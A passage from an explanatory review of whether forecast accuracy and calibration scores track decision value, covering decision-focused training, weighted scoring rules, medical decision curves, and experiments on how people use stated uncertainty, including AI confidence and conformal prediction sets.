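The two-stage method can also fail with unlimited data and a perfectly accurate predictor, if it predicts the wrong quantities. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) studies the common practice of predicting the average of each uncertain quantity separately and then optimising as if those averages were certain. This is harmless when the costs depend linearly on the quantities, but it can lead to very poor decisions when the costs involve products of quantities that rise and fall together.

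Suppose an ambulance service is choosing between two sites and wants the one with the lower total travel time, which is the number of calls multiplied by the travel time per call. At the first site, both numbers are 1 on fair days and 3 on snowy days, and half of all days are snowy. Each number averages 2, so a planner who multiplies the averages expects a total of 4. The true average is 5, because the total is 1 on fair days and 9 on snowy ones. If the total at the second site is always 4.5, the planner wrongly chooses the first.

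This error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a storm comes one day in M, and both numbers equal M on that day and zero on every other day. Each number averages 1, so the planner expects a cost of 1, but the true average cost is M. A site that always costs 2 would be M/2 times cheaper. Training on the decision avoids the mistake by raising the predictions for the first site until the planner rejects it.

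Cameron and colleagues prove that the gap between two-stage and decision-trained costs can be unbounded when predictions are multiplied together, and that any nonlinear way of combining predictions can produce some gap. They also use earlier results on the harm from ignoring correlations. In a network-flow problem with d uncertain quantities, the two-stage cost can exceed the decision-trained cost by a factor that grows at least in proportion to 2^d. In a problem of choosing sets to cover uncertain needs, the factor grows a little more slowly than √d.

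These are worst cases, built to make the method fail. In simulations of choosing facility sites, Cameron and colleagues found that the gap widened as demand and travel time became more strongly correlated. They also identified published applications that multiply separate predictions in this way, but could not measure the losses because they could not obtain the raw data.

The ambulance service could fix this failure without training on the decision, either by predicting the product of calls and travel time directly or by estimating how the two vary together. The two-stage method in the 2023 comparison estimates a whole distribution, so it avoids the failure if its family of models allows for the correlation. Cameron and colleagues also show that training on the decision can't always fix the failure, because in some problems no single set of predicted values leads to the best plan.

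### Data, flexibility and changing conditions

Sample size matters mainly in relation to the flexibility of the model. A correct model may have too many parameters to estimate well from a small sample. Elmachtoub and colleagues warn that a smaller model may then do better even though it is wrong, and once a planner has settled for such a model, integrated training may be worthwhile. With more data, the planner can use a flexible model that is close to correct, which helps the two-stage method. Integrated training therefore has its clearest advantage when data are plentiful but the model must stay simple, perhaps so that staff can understand it or so that it runs quickly.

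Training on the decision also works better when the objective is stable. Suppose the price of the grower's covers rises from 1 to 16, so the grower should now use them only in frosts of more than 4 degrees. With the old least-squares line, the grower would use them above 3.33 degrees, which adds 0.14 a night to the lowest possible cost. With the decision-trained line with a slope of 10.2, the grower would use them above about 2.5 degrees, which adds 0.7. A line that predicts damage of x also reaches 1 at x = 1, so it was just as good at the old price, and the original training did not favour either line. At the new price, however, it would lead the grower never to use the covers, at an extra cost of about 36 a night. A grower who expects prices to change often may do better to estimate the damage accurately, ideally with a curve.

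Changes in the data can favour either method. If the next winter has no frosts harder than 6 degrees, a least-squares line fitted to frosts of up to 12 degrees costs the grower twice as much extra per night, because the frosts it gets wrong are twice as common. The decision-trained line still puts the switch in the right place. Some shifts don't affect the best decision. In Liu's two-route example, adding 5 to the cost of the variable route wherever x is below 1 doesn't change the driver's best choice, because the driver already avoids that route there, but a least-squares line refitted to the new data would still move.

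A correct model has the advantage when cases that were rare in training become common. If it has the right relation between the features and the outcome, it stays right after the shift. A misspecified model trained on the decision may do well on common cases by accepting errors on rare ones. After the shift, the planner has to retrain it, and may not yet have enough data from the new conditions.

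## Do standard accuracy and calibration scores track the value of decisions?

Training a model on a decision requires knowing the decision. Researchers who compare forecasting methods on a public benchmark usually don't know it, so they rank the methods by general-purpose scores such as accuracy, the Brier score, log loss (the logarithmic score) and expected calibration error. They assume that a method with a better score will also be more useful. Schneider and colleagues examined this assumption, first by proof, then by experiment.

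They call a score decision-aligned if it ranks forecasts as expected utility would under some weighting of the decisions people might face. Let U_θ(f) be the utility of acting on the forecasts f in decision θ, and let π(θ) be the weight on that decision. A score M, for which lower is better, is aligned if there is a weighting π such that, for any given outcomes, some strictly increasing function h satisfies

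h(M(f)) = −∫ U_θ(f) π(θ) dθ.

The function h can stretch or shift the scale of the score, but it can't change which of two sets of forecasts ranks higher or break a tie between them.

### The users implied by each score

For yes-or-no decisions, θ is the cost-loss ratio c. Every proper score is a weighted average of decision losses, and the table gives the weights for four common scores. It also gives the expected results for P and Q, the two calibrated frost forecasters compared earlier.

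| Score | Implied weight on ratio c | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All at 0.5 | 86% | 86% |
| Brier score | 2 at every ratio | 0.112 | 0.106 |
| Log loss | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 0.371 | 0.362 |
| Expected calibration error | None exists | 0 | 0 |

P was the better choice for the grower with a cost-loss ratio of 0.12, but none of the four scores favours it.

Accuracy is a suitable measure only when a false alarm is exactly as bad as a miss, which is rare in medicine or criminal justice, but it is still the usual choice. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% of such papers reported a proper score.

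Log loss puts slightly more total weight on ratios between 0.001 and 0.01 than on ratios between 0.1 and 0.5. Schneider and colleagues call this pathological, because at extreme ratios one kind of error does almost no harm and people can do well without a forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, the weight matters less than it seems, because a user with a ratio of 0.001 has an average decision loss of at most 0.001. It matters a great deal when a forecaster assigns a near-zero probability to an event that then happens.

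### Why calibration error has no implied weights

Analysts usually calculate expected calibration error from the average forecast in each bin, so the effect of changing one forecast depends on the others in its bin. Suppose the forecasts for Monday and Tuesday both fall in the bin from 0.4 to 0.6, and frost comes on one of the two nights. If Tuesday's forecast is 0.55, raising Monday's from 0.45 to 0.55 moves the average from 0.5 to 0.55 and raises the calibration error from 0 to 0.05. If Tuesday's forecast is 0.45, the same change lowers the error from 0.05 to 0.

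A grower with a threshold of 0.5 would cover the crop on Monday only after the change. Whether that helps depends on Monday's weather, not on Tuesday's forecast. The grower's total utility is a sum over nights, and so is any weighted average of such utilities, so no weighting can reproduce a score in which the effect of one forecast depends on another. Schneider and colleagues prove this for any score with that property, including several that measure how well a model's uncertainty identifies its errors.

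Calibration error can still put an upper limit on the harm to users, as Hu and Wu's bounds show. But an analyst often can't use such bounds to determine which of two forecasters is more useful, because the two ranges of possible losses may overlap.

Proper scores also fail to track the value of some kinds of decision. A planner who can choose only ten cases from a large pool cares about which ten rank highest. Adjusting the forecasts for the remaining cases, without moving any into the top ten, changes the Brier score but not the planner's result. None of the seven classification scores that Schneider and colleagues examined is aligned with this task.

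They also consider a user who can either accept a model's numerical prediction and incur a loss equal to its squared error, or refer the case to an expert for a fixed fee. The user should refer the case when the model's stated variance exceeds the fee. Mean squared error ignores the stated variance, so it suits only someone who never refers a case. Log loss for normal distributions is aligned only if the fees and variances have a positive minimum, and it then puts half its weight on fees less than twice that minimum.

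### Scores with explicit weights

Schneider and colleagues propose that researchers choose a type of decision and a plausible weighting, then score forecasts by their average loss under that weighting. They call these scores prior-weighted utility metrics. For yes-or-no decisions they use the weights 110c(1 − c)⁹, a beta distribution that peaks at a ratio of 0.1 and puts 90% of its weight between about 0.03 and 0.36. The weights reflect their view that a miss is usually much worse than a false alarm. P scores 0.063 and Q scores 0.067 with these weights, so P ranks ahead of Q, as it does for the grower.

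They tested the metrics on ten classification models and ten regression models, using five datasets for each type. They ranked the models by score and by utility, then measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's τ. This is the share of model pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a τ of 0.8 means that the rankings agree on 90% of pairs. The table gives the median τ for yes-or-no decisions over 100 repetitions.

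| Dataset | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration error | New metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Radar signals (ionosphere) | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Mushrooms | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Sonar | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The new metric did best on every dataset, but the test favoured it because the cost-loss ratios came from the same distribution as its weights. Log loss and the Brier score were still reasonable guides. Calibration error was the worst of the four metrics throughout.

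The differences were larger when users could refer cases to an expert. The median τ ranged from 0.33 to 0.92 for the metric designed for that task, and from −0.48 to 0.81 for log loss. Every score performed poorly when the task was to pick the top few cases in classification. Even the metric designed for that task had a median τ of 0.24 or less on three of the five datasets.

The case studies are a better test because their payoffs did not come from the chosen weights. One uses a Belgian wind farm that sells electricity a day ahead and faces penalties if its output differs from its bid. Schneider and colleagues trained models on data from June to November 2024 and simulated bidding in December, using a rule that withholds bids when the forecast is too uncertain. They then resampled the days of December 100 times.

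| Score | Median τ with profit | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| Log loss | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| New metrics (two versions) | 0.16 and 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 and −0.11 to 0.42 |

Every range includes zero, so the advantage of the new metrics is modest. A τ of 0.16 means a metric ordered about 58% of pairs of models correctly, compared with about 55% for mean squared error. The results also come from one month at one farm. The evidence that log loss and calibration error were poor guides to profit there is stronger than the evidence that the new metrics were good guides.

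In a study of credit approval, the metric for yes-or-no decisions most closely matched the lender's returns, even though the lender's thresholds were far from the assumed weights in one of the two datasets. In a study of peer-to-peer lending, the metric for picking the top few cases came second.

### Similar weather scores, different costs

Weather forecasting provides evidence that doesn't depend on these metrics. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compares a conventional model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model. It scores their European forecasts for 2021 with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature by summing it over every possible threshold.

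For night-time temperatures 15 days ahead, the two models had similar scores. Raeth and Ludwig then simulated growers who used the forecasts to decide whether to protect their plants. Relying on ArchesWeatherGen lowered costs by up to 15% for hardy plants, which die only in severe cold, but raised them by up to 11% for plants that mild cold can kill. A grower who compared only the models' overall scores would not have seen this difference.

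For a wind-power producer choosing how much electricity to promise, the models led to similar costs. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that this decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds, as the CRPS does, so the score is a better guide. They found no published cost functions for weather decisions, so they invented plausible ones. They also checked each model against a different weather record, which may explain some of the differences.

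### Decision curves in medicine

Medical statisticians have long had a way to compare models without settling on one threshold. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006. The analyst picks a threshold probability p_t, above which a patient would choose treatment, and calculates

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × p_t/(1 − p_t),

where n is the number of patients. A threshold of 5% implies that leaving a case untreated is 19 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, so each false positive subtracts 1/19 of a true positive. The decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually alongside the results of treating everyone and treating no one.

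Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, consider cancer that may have spread to the lymph nodes. Missing it can be fatal, and removing the nodes is relatively safe. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease. A sensitive test finds 190 of them but also flags 400 healthy patients. A specific test finds 100 and flags 40 healthy patients. At a treatment threshold of 5%, the sensitive test has a net benefit of 0.19 − 0.40/19, or about 0.169. The specific test has a net benefit of about 0.098, below the 0.158 from treating everyone.

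The Brier score ranks the tests in the opposite order. If a positive result counts as a probability of 1 and a negative result as 0, the sensitive test scores 0.41 and the specific one 0.14. This penalises the sensitive test heavily, because only 32% of the patients it flags have the disease. But the specific test still scores better, at 0.117 against 0.139, when the probability for each result is the actual share of patients with that result who are ill. The F1 score, a common alternative in machine learning that combines the share of flagged patients who are ill with the share of ill patients flagged, is also better for the specific test. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, report the same problem in another cancer example.

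Assel and colleagues conclude that the Brier score does not measure clinical value. *A Consequentialist Critique* replies that the fault lies in the range of thresholds. At any single threshold c, it shows that

net benefit = prevalence − (average decision loss)/(1 − c),

so net benefit and decision loss rank models identically. The Brier score averages over all thresholds, including many that no doctor would use for this disease. The paper's remedy is to average only over a plausible range. The analyst moves every forecast below the range up to its lower end and every forecast above it down to its upper end, then ranks the models by the Brier scores of the adjusted forecasts. With a range of 5% to 20%, the sensitive test scores 0.148 and the specific one 0.158, so the ranking now agrees with clinical judgement.

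Which model a clinic uses can depend on the range of risk thresholds over which the models are scored. Doctors disagree about whether a woman's risk of breast cancer should exceed 1.66%, 2% or 3% before they offer her the preventive drug tamoxifen. *A Consequentialist Critique* compared four models on screening data. A model adjusted to do well near 2% had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but the best score over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%.

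Decision curves are criticized mainly because they don't give an overall ranking when they cross. The two lymph-node tests have equal net benefit at a threshold of 20%, and the more specific test is better above it. Averaging the curves is awkward because net benefit gives a true positive the same value for every patient. Patients who agree on the value of survival may differ in how much they mind the side effects of treatment, so successful treatment may be worth less to some of them. Decision loss avoids this problem by keeping the harm of the untreated disease fixed and varying the burden of treatment, but it assumes instead that a missed case does the same harm to every patient.

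### Learning the weights from past decisions

An organisation can estimate the weights from records of its results. In *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025) start from the CRPS and train a neural network to stretch the scale where errors do more harm to the decision and compress it where they do less. The network applies the same increasing transformation to the forecast and the outcome, then rescales the score to match the decision's actual profit as closely as possible. These restrictions keep the score proper.

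In a test with artificial data, the network recovered the true weights almost perfectly. In a more realistic test based on tuna prices, a seafood distributor decided each month how much to buy before knowing demand. On new data, the average correlation (τ) between score and profit rose from 0.15 with the ordinary CRPS to 0.73 with the learned score. In one of the two subsets, the correlation rose from −0.22 to 0.70.

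At each level of demand, the CRPS weights all cost-loss ratios equally. In the learned score, the network can put more weight on some levels of demand, but even with more data it couldn't concentrate on the distributor's own ratio, which determines the quantile to order. Shahroudi and colleagues suggest adding prices and other details of the decision.

The method also needs many examples of the decision and its results. Someone with those examples could often compare forecasts directly by the profit they would have produced. A learned score is therefore most useful when simulating the decision is slow or expensive, and it offers little to a benchmark designer who doesn't know the users.

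Ordinary scores can still help when the decision is known. Stratigakos, Pineda and Morales (2025), in *Decision-focused linear pooling for probabilistic forecast combination*, looked for the best weights for averaging several forecasts of solar or wind power. Choosing weights to improve a standard score did not always lead to better decisions. When they instead chose weights to improve a mixture of that score and the cost of the decisions, the decisions consistently improved, and so did the forecasts' accuracy.

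### Every weighting is a guess about users

Critics can object that choosing weights replaces a neutral score with somebody's guess. That guess may be bad for some users. The beta weights used by Schneider and colleagues put less than 0.1% of the total weight on ratios above 0.6, so a forecaster could serve builders badly with almost no effect on the score.

No standard score is neutral either. The Brier score puts 40% of its weight on ratios above 0.6, which is implausible for a disease that is deadly and easy to treat. Whether the weights are equal also depends on the scale. The Brier score weights all ratios c equally, whereas log loss weights all values of the log-odds, log(c/(1 − c)), equally. These are different assumptions about users, and neither is a natural default.

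A better argument for standard scores is that researchers can't adjust them to favour their own method. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that someone could choose weights strategically. They recommend that researchers state the weights, report results for at least two types of decision, and include the standard scores as well. Fixing the weights before seeing any results would also help.

A moderately wrong guess about the distribution of ratios may do little harm. When Schneider and colleagues moved the peak of the true distribution from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, their metric for yes-or-no decisions remained among those that agreed best with utility. One likely reason is that some models were better than others at nearly every ratio, in which case most proper scores would rank them similarly.

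An analyst can check this before choosing any weights by drawing a Murphy diagram, which plots decision loss against the cost-loss ratio. If the curves cross, as they do for P and Q, a rough idea of the users' cost-loss ratios may be enough to choose between the models.

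## Do people decide better when they are told the uncertainty?

Most of the comparisons so far are based on the assumption that users believe the forecast and choose the best response to it. But people may misread a probability, distrust it or follow their own rule, so a better forecast may not lead them to a better decision. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested this by giving people the same forecast in different forms and comparing their choices.

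### Salting the roads

*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) adapts a task devised for *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information* (Roulston, Bolton and colleagues). *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports the experiments in full.

In the first experiment, 304 students from psychology courses at the University of Washington played the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 winter days. Salting the roads cost $1,000. Leaving them unsalted cost nothing on a mild night but $6,000 if the temperature fell to freezing. The cost-loss ratio was one sixth, so salting was cheaper on average whenever the chance of freezing was 17% or more. Players who managed their budgets well earned a few real dollars.

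Every player saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. Others saw a recommendation from a computer that applied the 17% threshold. The forecasts were off by about 3°F on average in half the trials and by about 6.5°F in the other half. The table shows how much more, on average, players' choices cost per day than the best possible choices.

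| Forecast | More accurate forecasts | Less accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 |
| Temperature and recommendation | $127 | $459 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 |
| Temperature and frequency | $89 | $320 |

Adding a percentage cut the extra cost by about a third. Over both halves, the difference was about 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a large effect. The recommendation alone did not significantly improve results, although a player who followed it every day would have had no extra cost. In a second experiment, with 169 people, explaining the arithmetic behind the recommendation or its long-run benefit did not lower costs either. LeClerc suspects that people resist advice that assumes a different tolerance for risk from their own.

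The table covers only the 150 players who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Among the 134 who saw the less accurate ones first, the form of the forecast made no significant difference. These players also trusted the later, more accurate forecasts less than the other players did. The benefit of probabilities may therefore depend on the accuracy of the first forecasts people see.

Few players worked out the threshold. Only two of the 155 who saw percentages or frequencies described anything like a cost-loss ratio, and those who named a percentage at which they would salt gave an average of about 31%. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, players who saw percentages wrongly left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for players who saw only temperatures. These mistakes added little to expected costs. At a 20% chance of freezing, not salting has an expected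 cost of $1,200, while salting costs $1,000. Players who saw the chances made up for these mistakes by salting less often than the temperature-only group when the risk was low and more often when it was high.

### Judging a decision without hindsight

Counting how often players turned out to be right would give misleading results. If the chance of freezing is 20% every night, a manager who never salts is right on 80% of nights but pays $1,200 a night on average, more than the $1,000 paid by a manager who always salts and is right on only 20% of nights.

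LeClerc also judged players by the expected cost of each choice, calculated from the true chance of freezing, because their final balances depend on luck. Skipping the salt at a 40% chance of freezing has an expected cost of $2,400, whether or not the roads freeze that night. Researchers can use this measure whenever they know the probabilities, as they do in a designed experiment. In the field, they usually have to average actual results over many decisions.

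With the more accurate forecasts, the best use of the probabilities would have cost $924 a night, and salting every night, the best policy without a forecast, would have cost $1,000. The expected cost was $1,015 for players given percentages and about $1,064 for players given only temperatures. With the less accurate forecasts, salting every night was the best policy, and players given percentages had an expected cost of $1,355. The probabilities made people gamble less, but with either kind of forecast the average player would have done better to ignore it and always salt. Always salting is a demanding standard, though, since the players didn't know at the start how often the roads would freeze.

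Studies of AI advice face the same problem. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers often measure "appropriate reliance", or whether people accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. Suppose a system's calibrated confidence is 80% for every answer and the user has no other information. The user should accept every answer, yet one acceptance in five would count as a mistake. A fairer test compares the user's results with what an ideal user could have achieved from the same information.

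### Reading uncertainty from a chart

Someone choosing a time or a quantity needs more than the chance of a single event. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) studied people deciding when to catch a bus, with payments that depended on their choices. One of the displays was a quantile dotplot, which might show 50 dots along a time line, each standing for an equally likely arrival time. A traveller who accepts a 10% chance of missing the bus counts five dots from the left and gets to the stop by the time the fifth dot marks. As with the shop's order, the costs determine which quantile to choose.

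When a chart showed the uncertainty as 50 dots, people's choices had an expected payoff of 97% of the optimum, 5 percentage points more than without any uncertainty information. Their decisions were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, down from 7. Cumulative curves, which show the chance that the bus will have come by each time, did nearly as well. Both charts did better than text, whose usefulness depended on which probability it mentioned. For example, telling a traveller when the bus is 99% likely to have come doesn't help if they need to know when it is 10% likely to have come.

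A chart that helps people estimate a quantity accurately may not be the best one for making a decision. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested intervals, density curves, quantile dotplots and animated samples of possible outcomes, each with and without the mean marked. The designs that produced the most accurate estimates of an effect's size did not lead to the best decisions. Marking the mean slightly biased both estimates and decisions, in a way that suggests people paid less attention to the spread. Designers therefore need to test a display on the decision it is meant to support.

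### Prediction sets in people's hands

People may find prediction sets useful even though, as Hullman and colleagues object, a set does not define which action has the highest average utility. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people. The three tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identify the emotion in an online comment, and identify the type of thing that a name in a sentence refers to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw a model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set whose size varied with the model's uncertainty. The lists and sets had the same coverage, and neither showed which labels were more likely.

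People given conformal sets were more accurate than people given fixed lists in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. In the emotion task, their accuracy was 59.1%, compared with 55.4% for people given fixed lists. The gain was greatest when the set contained a single label. The sets were smaller on average than the lists, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a shorter list from that of knowing how uncertain the model is.

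The model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time in the emotion task, well above the accuracy of the people it was helping. It was also more accurate than they were in the task about names. An organisation that cared only about accuracy would have done better to use the model alone in those two tasks.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared conformal sets with stronger alternatives, which showed the model's top choice or top ten along with their probabilities. They asked 600 people to label photographs from 1,000 categories, with a 25-cent bonus for each correct label. Some photographs were distorted in ways the model had not seen in training. The table shows people's estimated accuracy for four kinds of image.

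| Images | No prediction | Top choice | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | – | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, easy | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, about 30 labels per set | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, about 91 labels per set | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Sets helped most when the image was hard and the set wasn't too long. On easy distorted images, people did better with the top choice and its probability than with a set. When the sets grew to about 91 labels, they helped no more than having no prediction, though people did worse with the other displays than with no prediction. Each combination of difficulty, distortion and set size had only ten images, so the exact figures may depend on which images the researchers chose.

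When people given sets of possible labels mislabelled an ordinary image, the set contained the correct label 60% of the time. The amount people would pay for an aid was a poor guide to how much it had helped them. They offered about $1.78 to use the sets again, although the sets had raised their earnings by about $0.98, and they offered slightly more for the top-ten list, which had raised their earnings less.

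Accuracy is a reasonable measure in these two studies because every correct label was worth the same. It wouldn't be reasonable for a doctor deciding whether a patient has a rash or melanoma, because one mistake is much worse than the other. The results therefore don't show whether sets help people avoid the worst mistakes, which is the main argument for using them.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

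Forecasters often leave out the uncertainty because they fear the public will stop believing them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether this happens in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. People read figures such as British unemployment, sometimes with a numerical range and sometimes with a sentence saying the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives the pooled effects from the online experiments, in standard deviations, compared with giving the figure alone.

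| Added to the figure | Trust in the figure | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal caveat | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Adding a range to the unemployment rate on the BBC website did not significantly change trust in the figure or in the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. Ranges may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source.

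*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 28 experiments, supports these findings. It found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the experiments had null results. Most of the experiments used fictitious communicators, so they are weaker evidence about a national weather service whose record people already know.

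The effect may vary with the kind of uncertainty and the reader, which the average would not show. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (0.09 standard deviations), while reporting disagreement among experts slightly lowered it (−0.12). In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) argue that the effect on trust depends on whether the evidence fits what people already believe. They expected people to lose more trust when the uncertainty weakens evidence for an existing belief. Van der Bles and colleagues found no such pattern for immigration figures. People's attitudes affected how much they trusted the figures but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

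Readers who wrongly thought a number was exact should trust it somewhat less when they learn its uncertainty. A forecaster should worry more about readers losing trust in the source, because they may then ignore later forecasts too. Giving a numerical range seems to carry little risk of reducing that trust.

### What people take words and ranges to mean

People also interpret the same verbal probability differently. In 1951 an American intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Softer words such as "estimated" or "around" may not convey any uncertainty. In online experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, adding them to a figure did not make people think it less certain.

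Ranges are more precise, but people may take their ends for absolute limits. The first of these experiments encouraged that mistake by labelling the ends of a 95% confidence interval "minimum" and "maximum". People may also overlook how wide a range is. When the researchers halved or doubled the interval, people's sense of how uncertain the figure was did not change significantly. People learned from the range that the figure was uncertain, but not how uncertain, which may matter to a decision.

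Even a reader who understands the range may not be able to use it. Suppose the forecast low is 35°F, with a 95% range of 28°F to 42°F. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of freezing is about 20%, just enough to justify salting. Few people could work that out, but the forecaster can tell them the probability directly.

### Warnings that prove false

When protection costs little and the danger is great, most good warnings are false alarms. A manager who salts the roads whenever the chance of freezing is 20% is right to do so, even though the roads would have been fine without salt four times out of five. People who see only the warning may conclude that the forecaster is unreliable. LeClerc notes that 40% of residents ignored mandatory evacuation orders before Hurricane Ike in 2008, though people may stay home for many reasons besides distrust of the forecast.

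Giving the probability seems to reduce this problem. LeClerc looked at nights on which salting was the right choice under both the more accurate and the less accurate forecasts. When the errors doubled, freezing became more likely on these nights, but players without probabilities salted less often (58% of the time instead of 63%). Players with probabilities salted more often (72% instead of 64%). A mild night looks like a mistake after a forecast of 32°F but is unsurprising after a 30% chance of freezing.

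Admitting uncertainty early may also protect trust when the evidence changes. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study by Batteux and colleagues in which people first read about the efficacy of a COVID-19 vaccine and then learned that the efficacy was lower than they had been told. Trust in the government representative generally fell, but it fell less among people whose first message had conveyed uncertainty.

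### Officials who want a single number

Many officials don't want to be told how uncertain a forecast is. Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers told a meteorologists' conference in 2013 that 61 models of a storm's track were no help to him. "We need less data and more decision-level information," he said, in a remark quoted at the start of LeClerc's dissertation.

The economist Charles Manski has argued for more than a decade that experts are too willing to give predictions without stating their uncertainty, a practice he calls "incredible certitude". One of his main examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills before the US Congress will cost. In 2010 it predicted that the health-care bill then under debate would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, although the figure depended on how employers, patients and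 insurers would respond to rules that didn't yet exist. Manski doesn't doubt the analysts' competence, but he objects that a single number hides how much the conclusion depends on assumptions. He wants them to publish a range of estimates under assumptions weak enough to be credible.

A legislator who would support the law only if it reduced the deficit needs to know whether the range of estimates includes an increase. The usual objection is that politicians can't use a range, and Manski likes to retell a story in which President Lyndon Johnson supposedly dismissed one with the words "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." This legislator can ignore the range if it includes no increase. Otherwise, a single number leaves out the possibility of an increase, which is the fact that matters most to that vote.

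Walsh's request is easier to meet than Johnson's. An engineer deciding whether to close a floodgate needs to know the chance that the water will rise above the wall, not see 61 storm tracks. That chance is also a single number, and it takes account of the uncertainty. The forecaster has to know the height of the wall to calculate it.

### Experts who have seen the same evidence

An expert usually knows things that the forecaster doesn't and ought to combine that knowledge with the forecast, but the two often rest on some of the same evidence. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a scan raises the chance to 50%. The scan has multiplied the odds by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. If a computer and a radiologist both read the scan this way, the right answer is still 50%. A radiologist who treats the computer's reading as independent evidence will multiply the odds by nine again and reach 90%.

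In a 2023 experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that professional radiologists double counted evidence that a computer's predictions already used. The radiologists also gave those predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. As a result, the predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, although the computer was more accurate than most of them. Seeing the patient's history, which the computer lacked, did help. Forecasters can reduce double counting by telling experts what evidence a forecast already uses.

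Stating confidence also helps less when people and computers find the same cases difficult. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment in which showing people an AI system's confidence did not improve their decisions. They knew when to doubt the system, but they found the same cases difficult and had no better answers of their own.

### Language models that state their confidence

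A language model can express uncertainty in ordinary sentences, which raises all these difficulties at once. In 2024 Band, Li and colleagues proposed rewarding a model according to how well its readers forecast. The model writes a few paragraphs on a topic, including statements such as "I am about 70% sure". A reader then uses the text to assign probabilities to answers to related questions, and a proper scoring rule turns those probabilities into the model's reward. The model therefore does best when its wording leads readers to calibrated and informative forecasts. This applies the idea of decision-focused learning to prose, with the reader replacing the optimiser.

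Training takes far more readings than people could supply, so another language model simulated the reader. The method improved calibration without making the answers less accurate. It assumes that people respond to stated confidence as the simulated reader does, which later experiments give reason to doubt.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer, then its explanation. They were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the answer. They had learned that the system had been right about 76% of the time in the past, and if it did about as well on these questions, they would have been right far more often by copying it. The explanations made them more confident but no more accurate.

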